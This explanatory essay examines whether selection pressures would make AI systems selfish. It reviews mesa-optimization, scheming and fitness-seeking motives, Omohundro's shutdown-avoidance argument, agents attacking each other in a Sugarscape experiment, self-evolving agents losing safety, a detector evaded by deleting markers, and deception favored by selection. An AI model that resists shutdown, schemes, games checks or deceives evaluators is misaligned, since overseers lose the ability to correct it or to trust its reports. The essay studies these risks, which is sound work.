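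How reassuring this is depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wanted only to continue existing might be content with a stored backup. An AI that wanted to leave more copies than its rivals would never have enough, because they could always leave more.

### Goals learned in training

A machine learning system may also learn a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). In the paper's terms, a system's purpose is the job that its designer or training shaped it for, while its goal is whatever the system itself tries to bring about. A bottle cap has a purpose, because a designer chose its shape to keep water in, but it has no goal. The paper calls a system an "optimizer" only if it searches internally through possible plans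 or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

Training is a search of this kind, through possible settings of a model's weights. If it finds a model that itself searches and plans, there are two optimizers, each with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the model a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that performed well. After training, the model acts only on the mesa-objective.

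In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that wants to reach doors and an agent that wants to reach red things earn the same reward, however long training lasts. After training, the programmers put the agent in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If it learned to want red things, it will navigate skillfully to those objects instead of the doors.

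Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as a parallel. Evolution acted as a base optimizer for inclusive fitness and produced human brains, which plan toward their own goals. Choosing not to have children can score very badly on evolution's objective. Sexual desire is a proxy for having children, roughly as red is a proxy for doors. They caution that the analogy is only evocative and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One difference is that evolution changes genes, which must then grow a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts the model's weights directly. They also say it is unclear whether a system needs internal search to have coherent goals, so their definition may not fit every system that behaves as though it wants something.

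AIs that evolved by reproducing might not value reproduction, which weakens the worry in Chalmers' passage. But the same gap between objectives weakens his reassurance that designers keep some control by selecting for certain sorts of action. A designer who copies only the deferential systems may get systems that value something that happened to go with deference during testing, rather than deference itself.

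### Three motives for the same behavior

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the behavioral selection model, a way of reasoning about which motives would lead an AI to act, during training, in ways that cause those motives to survive and influence its later behavior. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, uses a graph of causes and effects. Each point in the graph is a possible result of the AI's actions, such as a high reward or a motive's continued influence after deployment.

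Suppose a company evolves an AI agent that books travel. Every week it tests a thousand variants and copies the ones with the highest customer ratings. One variant, the copy-seeker, wants to be copied. Another, the schemer, wants a certain airline to dominate world travel thirty years from now, and has worked out that it can only influence this if it is copied. A third, the pleaser, wants customers to click five stars, and it also likes short replies and cheerful greetings, because these usually went with high ratings. All three are polite and quick and tell customers what they like to hear, so they get the same ratings and the company copies them equally.

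More selection would not favor copy-seekers, schemers or pleasers over one another, because all three leave equally many copies. However long selection continued, the population would contain them in the proportions that variation produced, apart from chance.

Then the company stops the weekly trials and gives the agents lasting control of the booking system. The copy-seeker might try to make itself hard to replace, perhaps by altering the records the company uses to choose next year's software. The schemer steers passengers toward its airline whenever it expects no one to notice, and it also tries to stay in service. The pleaser keeps trying to get five-star ratings. All three have a record of excellent behavior, so the company can't tell from that record alone which one it has.

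*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls such motives fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges (clumsy patchworks that work). Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason why some might be more likely than others. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in every situation, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer must also reason that being selected matters only as a means to its plan. Training never requires this extra reasoning, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. This argument rests on simplicity and would need experiments to support it.

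A variant that sincerely wanted to help customers would do slightly worse in the company's trials, because it would sometimes tell them things they didn't want to hear. If it left 2% fewer copies than the pleaser each week, the ratio of its copies to the pleaser's would halve in about 34 weeks. *Fitness-Seekers* says developers can reduce this disadvantage by inoculation prompting. They tell a model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable there, to keep a model that does so from learning to be deceptive in general.

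Human evolution seems to have produced mostly kludges, perhaps because hunger, fear and lust were in place long before any animal could plan around its own reproduction. If artificial evolution started from a language model, the model would have been trained on text about natural selection and could represent being copied as a goal from the start. This makes human evolution a less reliable guide to what evolved AIs would want.

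### Staying in existence as a means

An AI could also seek its own survival without having been selected to do so. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have drives to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals unchanged, because these help with almost any goal. By drives he means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

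Take a system that wants to translate as many documents as possible and expects to translate a million more if nobody switches it off. There is a 10% chance that its operators will. If they do, a replacement will translate some number of documents instead. The system has a reason to prevent the shutdown whenever

*p* × (*V* − *R*) > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *V* is what the system would achieve by continuing, *R* is what its replacement would achieve, and *c* is the cost of preventing the shutdown, all but *p* in documents. With no replacement, it should be willing to give up as many as 100,000 translations to stay on. The system has no fear of death and no interest in itself. It prevents the shutdown only because documents would otherwise go untranslated.

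If the replacement translates just as well, *V* − *R* is zero and the system has no reason to avoid being replaced. If the replacement translates better, the system should let itself be replaced. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a similar case, in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger can take over. An AI that wants to use as few resources as possible is another exception, and presumably so is one that wants to do whatever its operators ask, including stop.

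An AI's response to being replaced could help distinguish Omohundro's kind of survival-seeking from an evolved attachment to life. An AI that valued its survival for its own sake would resist replacement even by a more capable system with identical aims, much as a person would not gladly die to make room for a more talented double. Boudry and Friederich set Omohundro's argument aside because it doesn't depend on natural selection. His argument also implies that an AI's reluctance to be switched off is, by itself, poor evidence of evolved selfishness.

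### Language models that could attack, share and reproduce

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested for survival behavior in language model agents that nobody had selected for reproducing. It adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s computer model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid, and used eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the agents. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 by stepping onto a food square, and died when its energy ran out. It could give energy to other agents, kill them and take theirs, or use 150 units to produce an offspring. The instructions explained these rules but set no goal.

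Agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and in a world with plenty of food their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of intrinsic reproductive drives. But the instructions listed reproduction among a few possible actions and gave the agents nothing else to accomplish, so the result is weak evidence of a drive.

In a harsher test, they placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In another, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, which it could reach only by crossing a poison zone they described as deadly. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked, shared or complied with the order to fetch the treasure. It also shows how often agents attacked when the instructions included an extra sentence telling them that they were players in a simulation game.

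| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared | Complied despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

When the path was safe, GPT-4o-mini complied in half its trials, and every other model complied in all of them. One attacking agent apologized to its neighbor, explained that it needed energy to survive, and announced the attack.

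The averages and spreads that Masumori and Ikegami report fit only six trials per condition, so 83% means five trials out of six. If the game sentence made no difference, a gap as wide as GPT-4o's would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. A model that attacks in a third of cases would get through six trials without an attack about 9% of the time, so zero attacks in six trials doesn't prove restraint. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials. Both also obeyed the order to cross the poison, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's text places Gemini 2.5 Flash's peaceful trials under the ordinary instructions, which is the reverse of the pattern in its table.

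Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's milder behavior in a "game" as a sign that its attacks reflected a real survival instinct. The opposite reading is at least as natural, since one added sentence nearly removed the behavior, which makes it look more like a response to the kind of story the model had been told. The instructions mentioned dying and killing and asked each agent for its thoughts and feelings, though Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behavior when they tried milder wordings of the attack option. Omohundro's argument offers another explanation for the refusals to cross the poison, since an agent that expects to die on the way may not reach the treasure.

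The attacks cannot have come from selection by reproduction. Gradient descent trained the models, and every offspring in the simulation ran the same model as its parent, which left little or no inherited variation to select from. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to the models' training text, which is full of human reasoning about survival. If they are right, human evolution influenced the agents indirectly, through books and websites.

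Anthropic's researchers have proposed a persona selection model that fits this account. In this model, a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how it behaves. A starving agent in a simulated world might then attack because starving characters in stories do. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* leaves open whether the later stages of training also give models goals of their own, and whether more intensive training will make them less like simulated characters.

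The experiment therefore shows that survival-seeking behavior can arise without selection by reproduction, but it doesn't test what such selection would add. It does suggest that models differ in ways selection could act on. In the same situation, one model killed in five of six trials and another shared in five of six. If agents like these passed on such differences when they copied themselves, and killing led to more copies, the agents that killed would become more common.

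### Whether reflection would correct evolved values

On the Kantian view, which Chalmers left open, a superintelligent descendant of evolved AIs might judge its inherited values irrational and drop them. People sometimes do something similar when they learn that an aversion to outsiders may be left over from ancestral conflicts and decide to trust it less.

The philosopher Sharon Street gives a reason to doubt that this would go far. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what people judge to be valuable. She argues against the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Someone who holds that view may deny that selection tended to push human judgments toward these independent truths, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if many of the judgments were correct. Or they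 may claim that selection favored ancestors who grasped the truths. Street finds this scientifically worse than the simpler explanation that judgments such as "I should care for my children" spread because people who made them raised more children. She suggests that if humans had evolved more as lions did, males might have felt strongly that they ought to kill offspring that were not their own.

On her account, reflection does not solve this problem, because people can assess one value only by relying on others, and selection influenced those as well. An evolved AI would judge whether to favor its own copies by its other values, and if the same process had shaped them all, it might conclude that favoring its copies was reasonable. More intelligence would help it find inconsistencies among its values and see their consequences, but would not necessarily give it different values to start from.

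Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have replied to Street that selection can't easily explain at least one moral principle, that each person's good matters as much as anyone else's, because acting on it would hardly have helped our ancestors. They take this as a sign that reason can reach the principle unaided, as it reached branches of mathematics that helped nobody survive. If they are right, a superintelligence that evolved by copying itself could reach the principle too. But it might not act on it, since on a Humean view a belief moves an agent only if the agent already wants something that the belief bears on.

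*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that reflection is the model's most important omission and might be the main cause of what AIs come to want. The post also says that cultural evolution explains much of human motivation, and predicts that AI motives will change in a similar way once AIs have better memory and can share what they learn.

How much an AI's values change may depend on the kind of motives selection gave it. Omohundro argues that a system with one clear goal has a reason to avoid any change to that goal. If so, an AI whose goal was to make copies of itself would treat moral reflection much as it would treat an attempt to reprogram it. An AI with a patchwork of drives is more open to revising them, because they conflict and it has to decide among them. People who came to care about distant strangers often began with feelings for those close to them and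 then noticed that strangers suffer in the same way. An AI whose drives included some concern for others could follow the same path.

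## Competition for resources among AIs that design their successors

An AI that can revise its own values can also decide what its successors will value. New traits arose from random changes in Tierra and in the evolved robots, but in an intelligence explosion each generation would design the next on purpose. Chalmers expects each system to pass on its own values. Evolved values might therefore stop changing once AIs began designing their successors.

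Whether they would stop depends on how skillful the designers are and whether they have rivals. A single AI that gives every successor exactly its own values preserves those values indefinitely. If it makes mistakes in copying them, they drift. If many AIs compete as they build successors, the values common among them can change even if no designer makes a mistake, because some lines of AIs grow faster than others.

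An equation that George Price published in 1972 keeps these effects apart. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews it before building a model of his own. Let *z* measure how strongly a system has some trait, *f* its fitness, *F* the average fitness in the population, and *z*′ the average trait among its offspring. Then

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*),

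where the last average counts each parent in proportion to its offspring. The covariance is the effect of selection. The other term is the effect of offspring differing from their parents.

Suppose 10% of a population of AIs want resources for their own sake, and these AIs leave 20% more successors than the rest. If every AI passes on its values exactly, the share of resource-seekers rises to about 11.8% in one generation. If the resource-seekers fail to pass on their goal 15% of the time, these errors cancel the gain from having more successors, and the share stays at 10%. With only one line of AIs, there is nothing to select from, so only copying errors can change its values.

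### Mistakes in self-modification

Software can copy itself far more accurately than animals can. A computer can keep several copies of a file and correct errors by majority vote. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, the majority will be wrong at that point about three times in a trillion, so a goal written in a file could stay unchanged through a very long series of copies.

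Building a more intelligent successor is harder than copying a file, because the new mind has to interpret the old goal and may do so differently. Harris expects that advanced AIs may design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. If each redesign had a 1% chance of losing a particular value, that value would have about an even chance of surviving 69 redesigns.

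Language model agents that modify themselves offer some evidence about how such losses happen. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested whether agents became less safe as they improved themselves by retraining their own weights, storing memories, making or collecting tools, or rearranging the steps in which they work.

For the weights, they examined models trained by a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding tasks and solves them. The trained models gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests than the models they started from. When the researchers tested a model every ten steps during a 200-step run, its safety declined gradually, although the tasks it set itself contained nothing explicitly harmful. An added round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the Absolute Zero training.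 Another agent, which learned to use a computer by practicing on its own failures, began to carry out harmful instructions that it had earlier refused and lost its habit of avoiding phishing websites.

In the memory experiment, the weights stayed fixed while a coding agent running one of Alibaba's Qwen models worked through three rounds of SWE-bench tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with those strategies in view. In the workflow experiment, software spent 20 rounds searching for a better workflow, starting from an agent that answered coding questions in a single step. It settled on three independent attempts followed by a step that chose among them. That step favored detailed answers, so when someone asked for malicious code, it could choose a working version over a harmless imitation. The table gives the results, including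 those after the researchers added a short instruction to each evolved agent. They told the first to treat its memories only as references, and the second to pay attention to safety when choosing an answer.

| Agent | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: before | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Memory: after | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Memory: after, with added instruction | 66.9% | 13.1% |
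| Workflow: before | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| Workflow: after | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| Workflow: after, with added instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

A simulated customer service agent changed much more abruptly. Its safety held steady for about 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60. In between, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

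Shao and colleagues measured behavior, and an agent can refuse less often without its values changing. Some of the failures look like inattention. When the researchers gave another Qwen model software projects containing hidden malicious code, it refused to turn them into tools only 7.28% of the time, but a single instruction to consider safety raised the refusal rate to 69.0%. The agents also were not trying to preserve their earlier behavior, whereas an AI that cared about its values would presumably test each successor for them. The experiments show that improving at one task can weaken a disposition that nobody is measuring. They did not include competing lines of agents, so in Price's terms they are mostly evidence about differences between parents and offspring.

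### Hutter's argument

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a contribution to the symposium on Chalmers' article, covers the remaining case, in which many designers compete. Hutter imagines a society of software agents intelligent enough to build the next, more intelligent generation, in a virtual world populated at first by copies of human minds.

People could give the first agents any number of goals, he writes, but "ultimately we will lose control", because AIs will build further AIs. He thinks the first society will probably contain many agents that both cooperate and compete. They all need computing resources, which will be scarce because the agents will soon use up however much there is. Agents that want to acquire resources will tend to get more of them than agents with other goals. The successful agents will spread and the others will perish. Before long, most agents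 will have the goal of competing for resources, whatever goals people gave the first ones.

The argument applies equally to agents made without artificial evolution, whether people programmed them directly or trained them by gradient descent. It even applies to brain emulation, the route Chalmers preferred. Even if each emulation kept its values perfectly, the more acquisitive ones might come to outnumber the rest.

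Hutter writes that hostility "will only be limited if this is in the virtuals' best interest", but he thinks limiting it often will be, so he does not expect constant war. As an example, he says economic competition has replaced most wars because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides, while trade usually benefits at least the stronger one. He expects the agents' world to be neither heaven nor hell, with the winners enjoying the struggle and the losers hating it.

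He also thinks competition will raise intelligence until the society approaches a population of AIXIs. AIXI is a theoretical agent he devised that would make the best possible decisions with unlimited computing power. He thinks AIXI would probably copy itself if it believed copies would serve its goals, and would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He suggests that in a society close to this limit, even a tiny advantage in intelligence might decide which agents survive.

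The weakest step is the claim that the other agents perish. An agent that grows more slowly than its rivals ends up with a smaller share of the total resources, but not necessarily with fewer resources. If its share fell from 50% to 1% while the total grew a thousandfold, it would have 20 times as much as it started with. Slow growers perish only if others can take what they hold, or if the total stops growing and they have to keep buying more. Property rights would protect them if the strongest agents respected those rights, so much depends on whether doing so benefits the strongest agents.

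Humans would be in a similar position. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. He considers the outward kind a threat because people would compete for resources with far more intelligent systems and could probably only flee, which would not work for long. In *Hutter on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson doubts that the displacement would be so quick. Farmers displaced foragers quickly because farming needs land, but industry needs much less of it, and farming continued alongside industry while the industrial economy doubled many times. If land matters little to an AI economy, he sees no reason to expect that economy to displace older ways of life quickly.

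This is less reassuring than it might be, because Hanson measures time in doublings of the economy. Hutter cites Hanson's suggestion that an economy run by superhuman machines might double every month or even every week. A hundred doublings would then take about eight years at the monthly rate, or two at the weekly rate. Hanson also suggests legal contracts under which people would pay AIs to stay loyal, as the old pay the young. Chalmers replies that humans may have too little to offer such systems, and he cites the dealings between indigenous and invading societies as a warning.

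### A single power

Hutter allows for worlds in which his argument would fail. A society might replace competition with worldwide collaboration if it could remove violators quickly. He thinks this might require a single world government, the loss of individual privacy and severe limits on freedom, and he compares such a society to an anthill or a beehive. A society could also consist only of conforming individuals, though they would lose their creativity. A world might also have only one inhabitant from the start. Hutter sets these cases aside to study worlds that competition would shape.

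He gives too little attention to the case of the single inhabitant, which an intelligence explosion might produce. If the first AI to improve itself got far enough ahead of every other project, it could prevent rivals from arising. Its mistakes in designing its successors would then matter more than selection.

Nick Bostrom had reached a similar view in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), though he was more worried about what competition would destroy. He imagines minds running as software that can copy themselves and replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules, and he describes two scenarios in which intelligence keeps growing but loses what made it worth having. In one, competition rewards minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to such modules, until a productive economy remains with nobody conscious in it. In the other, minds survive but only work, because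 play, art and friendship take time that a rival could spend earning.

Bostrom's remedy is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which he calls a singleton. It could be a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine. This power would change which traits are advantageous, for example by taxing or forbidding the strategies that were crowding out everything else. In effect, it would turn selection by reproduction back into selection by score, worldwide.

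A singleton would have to exist before competition had gone too far, and Chalmers sees this as a problem for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposed "AI nanny". A system that can police all other AI projects is much harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so Chalmers argues that by the time the nanny is ready, someone will probably have built an ordinary system a level above it. Very extensive international coordination might avoid this, but he doubts that it is feasible. A singleton with bad values would also have no competitor to check it, so people would have to work out how to give an AI good values earlier and with less room for error.

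### Gathering first and spending later

Some people go further than Hutter and think natural selection refutes the view, which Chalmers takes from Hume, that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal. Suppose all the superintelligent AIs in the world want to make paper clips, and an error leaves one of them wanting only to exist. It no longer uses resources to make paper clips, so it grows faster than the others and eventually replaces them. On this view, any goal other than existing uses up resources, so competition eventually removes it.

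Hume's claim is about which minds are possible, and this example is about which ones would last, so the example would not refute the claim even if it succeeded. It may not succeed, because the paper clip makers would have every reason to guard against such errors and to destroy the one that differed while it was still weak. Doing so would lead to more paper clips in the long run.

AIs that want to make paper clips could stop making them for a while. Suppose an AI that reinvests everything doubles its resources each year, while one that spends a tenth of each year's gain on paper clips grows by only 90%. After 20 years the first AI is about 2.8 times as large as the second, and after 100 years about 170 times. But an AI that wanted to make as many paper clips as possible would reinvest everything in the early years, grow exactly as fast as an AI that only wanted to exist, and make its paper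 clips at the end. Selection acts on how fast each AI grows, so it could not favor either goal over the other.

Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Carl Shulman's blog, works out this reply for two civilizations that start colonizing space at about the same time. The Locusts want only to spread, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. Both send out self-copying probes, but the Eudaimonians' probes carry an extra instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to colonize. The instruction might add a billionth to the data on board and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the random differences that meteorites and uneven distances between stars would cause.

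In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually decide the outcome. Reflective Disequilibrium points out that the real universe is expanding, so only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable and selection has limited time. Hutter's suggestion that tiny advantages might decide everything is therefore doubtful when the contest is short or noisy. In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that patient colonizers could keep a large share of the final resources if they controlled much of the frontier at the start, but added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human.

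This is a good reply to the claim that selection must eventually remove every goal except survival, but it depends on conditions that an AI society on Earth might not meet. The probes' race eventually ends, but competition for the same data centers may have no such end point, and an AI that turned to its real goals while its neighbors were still growing could be attacked by them. Shulman expects the great distances between stars to make defense easier, a protection that AIs on one planet would lack. The AIs must also copy their goals faithfully, including through any redesigns, until the race ends.

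Some values also make it easier for an AI to be patient. An AI that wants as many happy lives as possible can wait a billion years to create them, while one that cares about the people alive now has to use some resources on them now. This might slow its growth only slightly, though. If it reduced the AI's growth by one part in 100,000 in each generation, the AI would take about 69,000 generations to fall to half the size of an initially equal rival. For software that copied itself daily, that is about 190 years, which leaves plenty of time for other arrangements to change the outcome.

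Unchanged values would not protect humans during the race. If every AI gathered resources first, each would behave like a Locust, whatever it planned to do afterward. People who lost their land and energy to the Eudaimonians would not benefit from the happy lives created later.

### When humans allocate the computing power

Hutter's argument begins with people losing control, but Harris asks what would happen if AIs designed their successors while people still decided how much computing power each line received. In his model, each program proposes new programs with fixed probabilities that depend only on its own code. He expects self-design to move in one direction, unlike genetic mutations, which are roughly reversible, so the possible programs form an infinite branching tree on which no line returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give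 to its descendants.

In the long run, success in this model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is roughly the average growth of a program's whole line of descendants. Selection therefore favors programs whose successors are also good at designing successors. Suppose program A triples in its first generation but designs successors that only replace themselves, while program B doubles and designs successors as good as itself. After one generation, A's line leads by three to two. After ten generations, A's line still numbers three, while B's numbers 1,024.

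In the basic model, fitness could decline forever, because every program could design a slightly worse one. Harris rules this out by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all just like the original. He proves that the population will then concentrate at the highest fitness that any reachable program has. Exact copying protects a lone AI's values, but among competing AIs it helps selection by preserving the best reproducer, whose values spread along with it.

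People could try to make the fittest AIs the most useful ones, but an AI may become fitter without being more useful. Suppose evaluators give two equally useful AIs, one honest and one deceptive, six units of computing power each for their work, and the deceptive one gets two more by making its work look better than it is. Harris shows that when deception increases fitness in this way, evolution selects for both capability and deception. If there is no limit to how harmful an AI can be, the outcome can be catastrophic even though fitness reaches its maximum.

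Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective test, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. This would remove one opportunity to deceive, though the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent got its perfect score from an automatic detector by deleting the markers the detector looked for. A computing task would also provide little evidence of whether an AI defers to people. He acknowledges that his AIs do not communicate with one another or adjust their designs in response to people's behavior. Real AIs might do both, and one that studied its evaluators could design successors to please them.

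## Hendrycks' argument that natural selection favors selfish AIs

Hutter and Harris both describe AIs that build other AIs. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts at an earlier stage, when people still build the AIs and choose which ones to use. He argues that natural selection can already work through these choices, as companies, armies and ordinary users keep the systems that serve them best and drop the rest.

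Hendrycks argues that selection happens in markets and wars, so it would affect AIs that engineers programmed by hand or trained by gradient descent just as much as AIs built with an evolutionary algorithm. He does not cite Chalmers, whose remark was only about evolutionary algorithms, a method that a cautious developer could avoid.

### The argument in steps

The argument has five steps:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, so natural selection will act on AIs.
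2. Selection among AIs may be strong enough to overwhelm people's efforts to make them safe.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and the mechanisms that sometimes produce cooperation will not lead AIs to cooperate with humans.
4. So the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish.
5. These AIs will be more capable than humans, so humans may lose control of their future.

Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because their users want different things. An army and an advertising firm will adapt the same AI differently, and so will two firms in the same business. One firm might tell its agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells them not to get caught. He also expects many AIs rather than a single dominant one, partly because a varied group usually makes better decisions than any one member and is less vulnerable to a single weakness.

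AI development easily meets the condition of heredity. A company can adapt last year's model or imitate a competitor's, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. An AI's fitness is how widely it spreads. Hendrycks uses web browsers as a comparison. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft now promotes Edge, which uses Chrome's underlying technology, so Chrome's design spread even to its rival.

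In an appendix, Hendrycks adopts stricter conditions from Godfrey-Smith, which require that the trait itself help cause some variants to spread more than others and that copying not be biased against the trait. These conditions exclude the population in which large parents have more offspring but some of those offspring are small.

The conditions for natural selection are so general that meeting them is little evidence of danger. Hendrycks lists car designs and musical genres among the things that evolve this way. He worries more about AIs because they can act on their own and could one day do without people, whereas a car design can't spread unless somebody builds the car.

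### How strong selection would be

Hendrycks considers it settled that selection occurs among AIs, and leaves open how strong it is. He names three things that would make it strong: many varied AIs, fast adaptation and intense competition.

On variation, Hendrycks cites the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. Suppose half of a population of AIs leave 1.1 exact copies each and half leave 0.9. The average number of copies per AI rises from 1 to 1.01 in a generation. If the two halves instead leave 1.5 and 0.5 copies, it rises to 1.25. Selection would therefore have almost no effect on a million copies of one model with the same instructions, because their fitness would barely vary.

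How fast natural selection changes AIs depends on how quickly generations pass. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime, which could happen if AIs constantly rewrote themselves. Selection would take much longer if each generation were a new commercial product. The selfish variant that took over in about three months of daily copying would need 48 years if a new model came out every six months.

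Hendrycks stresses competition most. He imagines commanders who expect a 10% chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons if they give them more freedom, and certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not. If more freedom would prevent defeat, they will grant it unless losing control would be more than ten times as bad as defeat. If both sides do this and the two risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control, and neither side gains an advantage.

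Hendrycks cites the change from programs such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to deep learning as evidence that competition has been eroding safety. People could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but deep learning systems teach themselves, and their developers often can't explain how they work or predict what they will be able to do. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for systems that can do things older programs couldn't. It is weaker evidence that they would accept systems that harm their own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Hendrycks grants that there are economic reasons to make AI safe but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them.

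He also declines to separate natural from artificial selection, because he thinks competition largely dictates what people select.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish when it helps an individual's own information spread, often at the expense of others. An animal's information is mostly its genes, and an AI's is presumably its code, weights or design. Behavior can be selfish in this sense without intent. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat them both. The fluke doesn't plan this, but the behavior gets it into its next host.

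Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly. His examples of selfish AI behavior include automating a task and leaving people jobless, pleading not to be turned off, and imitating a dead relative so well that the family grows attached. An AI that helps developers build more capable but less understandable AIs also counts, because it reduces human oversight. The definition would even apply to older machines that replaced workers, such as power looms.

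This definition of selfishness makes it easier to show that selection favors selfish AIs, but it also makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Early in the paper, Hendrycks says that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", but his definition doesn't support that claim about what they want. An AI that wanted only to please its users would be selfish in his sense if its popularity put other people out of work. Such an AI could still do a great deal of damage, but its users could probably correct it, which is much harder with an AI that wants to stay in power.

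Hendrycks expects selection to favor some good traits, since people adopt AIs that are accurate and cheap. But an AI that merely seems useful may spread just as well, for example by telling its users what they already believe. An AI embedded in a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An AI that gains influence and money can do more for its owner, and more to make sure the owner keeps it.

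Weak moral limits could also be an advantage. Suppose an agent could make $50,000 illegally, with a 10% risk of being caught and fined $300,000. Taking the chance earns $20,000 on average. An agent with a strict rule against breaking the law forgoes this money, so a company whose agent has no such rule grows faster. The advantage disappears only if the fine is at least $500,000, because a 10% risk of that fine cancels out the $50,000 gain.

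Hendrycks predicts "fitness convergence" in the longer run. AIs able to edit their own values could make themselves care only about spreading, and they would outcompete the rest. Shulman's argument about patient colonizers is also a reply to this claim, provided that the race has an end.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

Researchers can test whether competition favors dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

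The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 training items, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each commented and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

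They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items. After training with text feedback, Llama's messages won 55.9% of the sales contests, 54.9% of the elections and 52.4% of the social media contests. Qwen's won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o, used as a checker, found bad behavior before and after this training.

| Task and behavior | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
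|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populism | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

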